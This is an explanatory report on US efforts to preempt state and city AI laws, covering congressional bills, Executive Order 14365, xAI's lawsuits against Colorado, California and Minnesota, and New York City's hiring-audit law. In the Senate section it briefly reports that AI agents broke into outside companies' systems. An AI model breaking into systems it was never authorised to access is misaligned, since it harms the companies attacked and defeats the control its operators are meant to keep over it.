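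To pass the Senate with 50 votes rather than the usual 60, the House's ban had to affect the federal budget directly, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made it a condition on federal money (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Cruz first proposed barring states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025), and later narrowed the penalty. A state could keep its AI laws if it could afford to lose the money, an approach that resembled Arizona's threat to withhold tax revenue from its cities.

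Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had recently passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. The new version would have lasted five years. It would have let states protect children online and artists' voices, but only if their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Seventeen Republican governors had already urged the Senate to drop the plan.

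Blackburn backed out of the deal during the voting session and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The amendment passed 99–1. Because the deal had already collapsed, the vote is poor evidence of how many senators would accept preemption in exchange for federal rules. Cruz has since resumed negotiating a bill that would override state laws.

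Two more attempts followed in 2025. In September a House member introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025*, which would have temporarily blocked certain state AI laws. It had no co-sponsors when the American Institute of Physics listed it. In November Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They had not released the text when the effort became known, and they later dropped the effort, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. In December President Trump turned to an executive order instead.

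### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published four pages of recommendations to Congress. They called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "fifty discordant ones", according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a critical analysis in an online law and policy journal. Congress would void:

- state laws that impose "undue burdens", including burdens on using AI for something that is legal without it;
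- all state regulation of AI development;
- state penalties on developers when someone else uses their model to break the law.

States could still enforce generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. According to the trade news site Biometric Update, they would also keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure and decide how their own police and schools use AI. Developers would face federal obligations only on child safety, mainly on age checks and sexualised content.

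The phrase "undue burden" comes from the Dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine under which courts strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce. Courts weigh that burden against the law's local benefits. Just Security notes that the White House's version leaves out the local benefits. A judge could therefore void a law for slowing the spread of AI even if it prevents serious harm.

The scope of the exemption for generally applicable laws is also unclear. Some states require employers to check automated hiring tools for racial and gender bias. Those laws apply an old rule against discrimination, but their text is specifically about AI, and the framework does not explain which of these facts determines whether they are exempt.

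A general law may also turn out not to cover AI. In lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, AI companies have argued that product-liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service, not a product. If courts agree, users would have no claim under that law even if Congress left it in force.

The White House has a better case for keeping states out of AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with effects on foreign policy and national security. Just Security responds that these are reasons for Congress to regulate, not to stop the states from doing so. That objection is persuasive against the framework, which has no rules on testing frontier models, but less so against a bill that has them.

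### The Great American AI Act

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, contained a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It made exceptions for generally applicable laws and for rules on the use of AI.

In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, every six months. Developers would also have had to report incidents within 15 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have run the system, though Roll Call reports that its authority under the bill would also have ended after three years.

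Bullock judged this the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, and used the Illinois audits to show why. Under SB 315, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The law vaguely requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and auditors to have "demonstrated competence", so auditors would compete to give their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of those who approve everything. It could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which would address vague frameworks like xAI's.

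Bullock nevertheless concluded that the draft would do more harm than good, because it blocked much more state law than it replaced. It would almost certainly have blocked part of a Texas law that prohibits developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. It would also have blocked AB 2013 and Colorado's SB 189, a milder replacement for the state's AI Act. The draft had no child-safety provisions and no equivalent of SB 189. Its three-year term would have stopped states from passing stronger frontier laws through 2029, when Bullock expects the risks to be harder to deny.

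Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, raised the same objection, telling Roll Call that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, supported the effort in general but worried that the audits could expose trade secrets. Labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

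Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in June that the White House was preparing a separate package with Blackburn that included protections for children and artists. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package was not "blanket pre-emption".

### Where development ends and use begins

Some commentators read the June draft as overriding only the three frontier laws and future laws like them. Whether they are right depends on what counts as development.

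The draft's definition covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting the goals of training, training or fine-tuning the model (adjusting it with further training) and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Many state laws regulate products offered to the public but also affect these earlier steps. For example, a state might require a company to check its training data for bias before releasing a model. The company would do that check during development, even though the release itself is part of deployment.

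A court could look only at what the text of such a law regulates, as courts do under the federal junk email law, which overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject. Or it could ask what the state law makes companies do in practice. Bullock thinks courts would probably take the practical approach, because the Supreme Court did so in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that had been treated inhumanely. The court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and struck it down, since otherwise a state could get around federal law by regulating the sale.

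Pittsburgh lost with a similar strategy on guns when it wrote its main assault-weapons rule as a limit on use.

Chatbot laws would be hard to classify under the practical approach. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, for example, applies to companies that operate chatbots, but a judge might block it if those companies could realistically comply only by retraining their models. The outcome could change as engineers find new ways to control models, even if the law stayed the same.

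The distinction between development and use may also become harder to draw as AI changes. Just Security gives the example of AI agents that adjust their own parameters while they work. A rule about these adjustments would concern a product already in use, but they look much like the fine-tuning that the draft counts as development.

Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty simply by naming the subjects on which states may not make laws, instead of a stage in a model's life cycle. Bullock suggested that if Obernolte and Trahan only meant to replace the frontier laws, an amendment making that clear would win over many opponents.

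### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Section 9 bars states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the section preserves generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on the AI that states themselves buy and use. AB 2013 should survive because it is not about catastrophic risk, as should most chatbot laws for children. The summary gives no end date for preemption.

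The federal duties increase with a company's size:

- **All frontier developers** must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new frontier model.
- **Large developers** must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. They have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.
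- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also have a licensed outside organisation assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Penalties can reach $1 million per day for each violation. The Secretary of Commerce can also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. The secretary can renew a final order with new findings. SB 53 gives California no comparable power. State attorneys general may choose to receive incident reports and enforce the federal penalties, so states would give up some power to write rules but could still help enforce them.

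This is a much fairer exchange than the June draft. Still, the federal duties do not match what states would lose in every respect:

- **Existing laws.** The word "new" could mean that section 9 blocks only future state laws. But the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets, so the sponsors probably intended to override them too.
- **The first year.** The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives large developers at least a year to publish a framework. If section 9 voided the state laws immediately, no law would require one in the meantime.
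- **Smaller models.** Commerce may raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Developers are learning to get more from the same computing power, so a future model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. If courts read section 9 to cover all AI developers, states could not require safety disclosures for that model either.

Congress could fix these problems with a few sentences. For example, it could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins, and let states regulate any developer the federal rules do not cover.

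The summary also leaves states some room to require a particular safeguard in a model or impose liability for harm the model causes, because neither clearly falls within its three areas. A company could still argue that such a law conflicts with the federal system, and a court might agree.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the bill as covering only the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Several AI safety organisations endorsed it.

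### Drafts in the Senate and from Anthropic

The Senate began separate talks after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems over the summer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care. Under that duty, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

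The bill would also override state AI laws, but it was unclear which ones because no text was public in mid-September. A duty of care would be stronger than a duty to publish a safety framework, so the public might well end up better protected than under the state laws if preemption covered only frontier safety. But if it also covered chatbots or deepfakes, a duty aimed at catastrophic risks would do little to replace the state protections lost.

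On September 16 a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to the Senate. It asked for mandatory safety standards and independent testing, and for states to remain free to go further. It said Congress should "not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements while supporting some state legislation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed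 an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Both features would make Anthropic's version weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which requires licences for the organisations that assess the largest developers and lets Commerce suspend a model without going to court first. A company has good reason to want a judge involved before the government blocks its product. But an imminent risk may leave little time for a trial, and the Act already provides an expedited hearing and an appeal.

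### A federal floor

On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. It would also create civil penalties and a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

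The outline suggests that federal safety rules don't have to come with preemption. Congress could gain the licensing powers and technical staff that Bullock wants without taking any power from the states. But a federal floor would not prevent the patchwork of state laws that Obernolte objects to, because each state could add its own requirements. The three frontier laws have much in common so far, but state requirements could diverge further, which would give companies a stronger case for a federal ceiling.

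Trahan published an updated summary of the FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

| Proposal | State laws voided | State laws saved | Term of preemption | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Nearly all laws specifically about AI | Generally applicable laws, in later versions | Ten years, later five | None |
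| White House framework (March 2026) | "Unduly burdensome" laws and all rules on development | Generally applicable laws, zoning, states' own use of AI | None reported | Child safety only |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws specifically regulating development | Generally applicable laws, rules on use | Three years | Frameworks, audits, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Generally applicable laws, rules on use, protection of minors | None in the July summary | The same, plus emergency orders |
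| Senate draft (September 2026) | State AI laws, extent unclear | Unclear | None reported | Duty of care, power to block models |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Some, with wording under revision | Unclear | None reported | Evaluations, power to block models through a court |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Stronger state safeguards | Not applicable | Frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers |

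Most of these approaches have a rough counterpart among the gun statutes. The moratorium resembles Florida's statute, which bars cities from regulating guns at all and sets almost no rules of its own. The White House framework is similar but has more exceptions. The June draft is more like Maryland's approach, in which the state overrides most city gun rules but has strict laws of its own. The FRONTIER Act preempts named subjects, as California does with gun licensing and registration. The SAFE AI Act outline resembles Colorado's law since 2021, which lets cities be stricter than the state but not more lenient.

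### Congress after the midterms

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November and will take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate negotiators' bill was the only one with a real chance of passing before 2027.

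The election makes another blanket moratorium unlikely, but Democrats cannot pass a federal floor alone. They would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump, who wants to limit state AI laws, could veto the bill. Any bill that passes will probably have to offer something to both sides, and the most obvious trade is narrow preemption in exchange for strong federal rules.

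Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. In October she released her own AI framework, which gives the federal government a role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

House members on both sides of the preemption dispute agree that Congress should act quickly. Obernolte, Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer all signed a September letter urging House leaders to move AI legislation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The FRONTIER Act and the outline of the SAFE AI Act both include safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers, and differ mainly on whether a state may require more.

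## How Washington has pressed states without a new statute

Congress has not passed any of the bills that would preempt state AI laws. President Trump has meanwhile tried to change those laws through lawsuits, grant conditions and federal agencies. He set out the plan in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it cannot void a state law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress preempts them. The order itself, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law", so it gives agencies only the powers Congress has already given them.

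### What Trump told the agencies to do

The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but the attorney general may use other legal arguments.

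The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Depending on how Commerce read the First Amendment, the list could include transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and AB 2013.

A state with a law on the list would lose some of its money from BEAD, the broadband programme that Senator Cruz had tried to use for the same purpose. The threat covers only "non-deployment funds", money for purposes other than building networks, and applies only as far as federal law allows. Trump also told every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could receive a grant if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the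 grant period. The law would remain in place but unenforced, like Tallahassee's old gun ordinances.

The last two instructions went to independent regulators. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was to explain when its own statute preempts state laws on AI outputs.

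| Instruction | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: litigation task force | January 10, 2026 | Set up in January. The department later joined a lawsuit against Colorado and supported one against Minnesota. |
| Commerce: list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | Unclear |
| Commerce: notice on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Unclear |
| FCC: proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Unclear |
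| FTC: policy statement on preemption | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July |
| White House: recommendations to Congress | None | Framework published in March |

S&P Global (2026) reported that a Justice Department memo of January 9 dealt with the task force, and that the Commerce Department was expected to publish its list of onerous state AI laws on time. Until Commerce names a law as onerous, no state loses broadband money under the order, and the FCC's 90-day period does not begin.

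In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force, this one on misuse. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### Colorado's AI Act and its critics

Trump's order named only one state law, Colorado's AI Act. The order claimed that the act's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results.

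The 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the broadest any state had passed on how businesses use AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, credit and insurance. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take steps to prevent discrimination, assess the systems' effects in detail and make disclosures to the state attorney general. However, the act let companies use AI to promote diversity.

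Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act but immediately called for changes to it. The technology industry also called for changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In 2025, legislators passed a bill that postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026.

In March 2026, before anyone had sued, Polis released a plan to drop the act's bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and rely mainly on notices to consumers. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) dates a similar framework from a state working group to March 17.

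### *xAI v. Weiser*

On April 9 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The company argued that the act would violate the First Amendment by making developers redesign their models' outputs to fit the state's views. It also made claims about due process, equal protection and interstate commerce, according to the National Law Review (2026).

On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the lawsuit on xAI's side. Bloomberg Law called this the administration's first court action to limit states' power over AI. The department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which limits when states may treat people differently by race or sex.

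Colorado's AI act required companies to guard against unintended disparities, such as a lender's software rejecting a larger share of applicants of one race even though nobody designed it to. The Justice Department, which joined xAI's lawsuit challenging the act, saw this duty as forcing developers to discriminate by race or sex. It also objected that the act's diversity exemption let them do so (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

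This was not a preemption argument. A win on it would have endangered other states' laws with similar duties or exemptions, but not a law requiring safety disclosures.

The same day, Weiser and the plaintiffs asked the court to pause the case, noting in their motion that legislators were working on amendments. According to Proskauer (2026), they added that Weiser did not intend to write rules under the act until the legislative session ended, or to enforce it until the rules were finished. The news site Rocky Mountain Voice called Weiser "a defendant who stopped defending," which is somewhat harsh, since he gave up little that he had planned to do soon.

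Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the agreement on April 27. *Minute Order* (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) bars Weiser from investigating or penalising any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI to block the law. The order applies to the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same session.

Chung reasoned that a pause would save the parties money and the court time, and noted that xAI did not oppose it. He did not consider whether the act was constitutional. No court ruled on that question before the legislature replaced the act, so Colorado's experience is not evidence that such laws are illegal.

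### The replacement law

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, four days after the pause began. The Senate passed it on May 7, and the House passed it 57 to 6 two days later. Polis signed it on May 14, according to Braidwood (2026), and its main requirements take effect on January 1, 2027.

Colorado's new law removes the detailed impact assessments and the disclosures to the attorney general, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). A business must still tell people when it uses an automated system to help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they get an explanation and can correct wrong data and ask for human review, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026).

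Only the state can enforce these duties. Individuals cannot sue under the law, and until 2030 a company generally has 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report).

The pause may therefore leave the new law unenforced for some time after it takes effect. Once Weiser adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask the court to block the law. If he adopted them on December 15, for example, xAI would have until January 12 to file, and the court would then need time to decide. Weiser could never penalise a company for violating the law in the meantime.

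Weiser's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but business groups still want more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding. The Chamber asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first duties.

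### The FTC's objection

Federal pressure continued after Colorado narrowed its act. On July 1, nearly four months late, the FTC voted 2–0 to propose the policy statement that Trump had ordered. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the proposal names Colorado's law as amended by SB 26-189.

The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the commission's theory that a company may break this ban if it steers an AI system's answers toward an undisclosed goal instead of what users asked for or reasonably expect. Under this theory, a state law that required such steering would conflict with the federal ban, so the FTC (2026) considers a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

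A policy statement describes how an agency intends to apply a statute. It is not a regulation, and a judge does not have to accept the FTC's view of preemption. Jung (2026) had warned in February, in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, that the commission has only limited power to preempt state law. In July, in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

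The theory fits Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, poorly. A business can tell a rejected applicant that it used software, explain the decision and have an employee review it, all without changing the software's output. The FTC could reply that the law also divides liability for discrimination between developers and the businesses that use their systems, and that a developer might adjust outputs to avoid lawsuits. But that liability comes from Colorado's older civil rights law, the kind of generally applicable law that the White House says it wants to leave in force.

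Companies may also be able to obey both state and federal law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* finds a way to do so in the proposal itself. A company could state prominently that it designed its system to put compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy users expect. Few companies would want to say this about their products, but a court would have less reason to find a conflict if doing so let them comply with both laws.

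Even a weak legal theory can put pressure on a state. If the FTC adopted the proposed statement, companies that complied with a state law might worry that the FTC would sue them for it, and they would have more reason to lobby for repeal. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that the proposal already makes it harder for businesses to plan. Gun preemption penalties, by contrast, fall on cities and their officials, not on gun shops that follow a local ordinance.

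### How much the pressure changed Colorado's law

Colorado replaced its act before any judge had considered the arguments against it. Many cities, including most of those challenged in Kentucky, have dropped gun rules in the same way. A government can decide to change a law because defending it looks too expensive, even if it hasn't lost a case.

But the timing suggests that Colorado would have rewritten its act even without the lawsuit. The governor had wanted changes since 2024, the legislature had postponed the act in 2025, and the March plan came more than three weeks before xAI sued. Brianna Titone, a state representative who co-sponsored the original act, told Bloomberg Law in April that she expected a rewrite before June 30. She said waiting until the end of a session was normal in Colorado for a subject this complicated.

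The pause also made the rewrite less urgent, because Weiser could not enforce the old act on June 30 whether or not legislators replaced it. They still passed a new one within two weeks.

Trump's order is harder to rule out as a cause. It came three months before the March plan, named Colorado, and threatened to withhold broadband money. It may have strengthened the act's critics or persuaded some of its supporters to accept a weaker law. Still, Colorado is a much weaker example of federal pressure than Tucson is of state pressure, because Tucson's council wanted to keep its ordinance on destroying guns, while Colorado's governor wanted the act changed.

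The lawsuit's clearest effect was the pause. Without it, Weiser could begin enforcing the new law in January 2027, at least against serious violations.

### States that went ahead

California and Minnesota have defended their laws against xAI in court, so far successfully.

xAI challenged AB 2013, California's law on training data. On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that decision. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

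Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 to pass the country's first ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The company argued that the law violated the First Amendment but, according to Fortune (2026), did not dispute that the state has an interest in stopping people from distributing such images.

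On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the department took no position on whether to block the law immediately, but argued that the law goes further than federal law. That alone would invalidate the law only if Congress meant to stop states from going further than the federal rules.

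The department's involvement also shows that the order's exemption for child safety gives states little protection, because it limits only what the White House may ask Congress to preempt, not which laws the Justice Department may challenge. By one estimate, people used xAI's Grok to make about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The court refused to block the Minnesota law on July 31 and again on September 4. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State." The judge noted that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, which suggested that it did not expect serious harm. Neither this ruling nor the one in California is final, but both laws remain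 in force.

These cases show why states are harder to intimidate than cities. Minnesota's attorney general has lawyers whose job includes defending state laws, and could oppose a well-funded company and the Justice Department at the same time. A small Kentucky city has to defend its rules out of a small budget, and its officials may face criminal charges. Minnesota legislators face no federal fine for voting for an AI law. The administration's main financial threat is the loss of grants, and courts limit the conditions it can attach to them.

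Other states have gone ahead with new rules too. Connecticut's AI law began to apply on October 1. Employers there who give notice of mass layoffs must now disclose whether AI played a part (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). California's rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*).

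Colorado added a law on chatbots in 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, its main requirements are that operators estimate users' ages, tell users that they are talking to an AI, and have procedures for conversations about suicide. The law's passage suggests that federal pressure had not made Colorado back away from regulating AI, although child safety is the subject on which the White House objects least to state laws.

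States can also act without passing any AI law. On October 14, attorneys general from eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company violated state laws on unfair and deceptive business practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). Those laws are generally applicable, so most of the bills before Congress would leave them in force.

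## City AI rules and the state laws that override them

Cities also regulate AI, but Texas and California have already barred theirs from making some kinds of AI rules. They used the same power over cities that most states have used to preempt local gun rules, which makes those gun laws a close precedent for state preemption of city AI rules.

### What cities regulate

Some city rules apply only to the city government, such as San Francisco's 2019 ban on the use of facial recognition by its police and other departments. Others apply to private businesses. Portland, Oregon, voted in 2020 to ban companies from using facial recognition in places open to the public. In 2024 San Francisco banned software that uses competitors' private data to recommend rents to landlords, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis passed similar bans.

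New York City has been especially active. Its council recently banned personalised pricing, in which a seller uses a customer's personal data to set the price, and its consumer agency has proposed rules on chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client warning *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). In September the mayor announced a moratorium on generative AI in schools, which *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) calls the broadest in the country.

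New York City also publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. State auditors pointed out this year that the list is limited by what the agencies choose to report, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). An audit the year before found that the state's own agencies had no effective system for governing AI.

### Local Law 144

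New York City's best-known AI rule is Local Law 144, which the council passed in 2021 and the city began enforcing in July 2023. It covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of its first months, the law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

An employer must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses such a tool and how to ask for another kind of assessment, but it has to offer one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

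The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, which gives men an "impact ratio" of 1 and women 0.8. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

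Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can post the result and keep using the tool, although the posted ratio may become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

#### What the studies found

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, while more than 98 percent of those companies used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

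That gap does not necessarily mean that disobedience is widespread. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision, so much applicant-tracking software falls outside it. Two companies could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot check. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, since nobody can tell whether an employer that has posted nothing has broken the law.

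Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law does not cover them. A discrimination lawsuit based on a bad audit could cost far more than the fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

The published audits are hard to trust. Most impact ratios in the early audits were above 0.8, but auditors left out the many applicants who had not given their race or sex. If the tool in the example above had also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data on this scale could often hide a ratio below the federal threshold. Some employers also erased earlier audits by posting each year's new one over the last at the same web address.

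#### Enforcement

The city assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the council that it was not a "subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the work. Mayuga also said there had been few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

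Six months later the state comptroller reported a likely reason. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and operators misdirected 75 percent of them. The state's auditors also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies that the department had already checked, and found at least 17 possible problems where the department had found one.

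The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. Since then it has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money and staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale. The firm advises companies to check now whether they use hiring tools that the law covers. In October Levine set out a plan to apply existing laws to AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

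Local Law 144 gives some support to the argument that cities lack the expertise to regulate AI, but much of the trouble came from how the council and the department wrote the rules. A state would have had the same problems if it had let employers decide whether they were covered and kept no central file of audits. The published audits are too few and too incomplete to show whether the law reduced discrimination.

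### How Texas and California override their cities

Texas enacted its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*) in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The act "supersedes and preempts any ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" that a city or other political subdivision adopts "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems."

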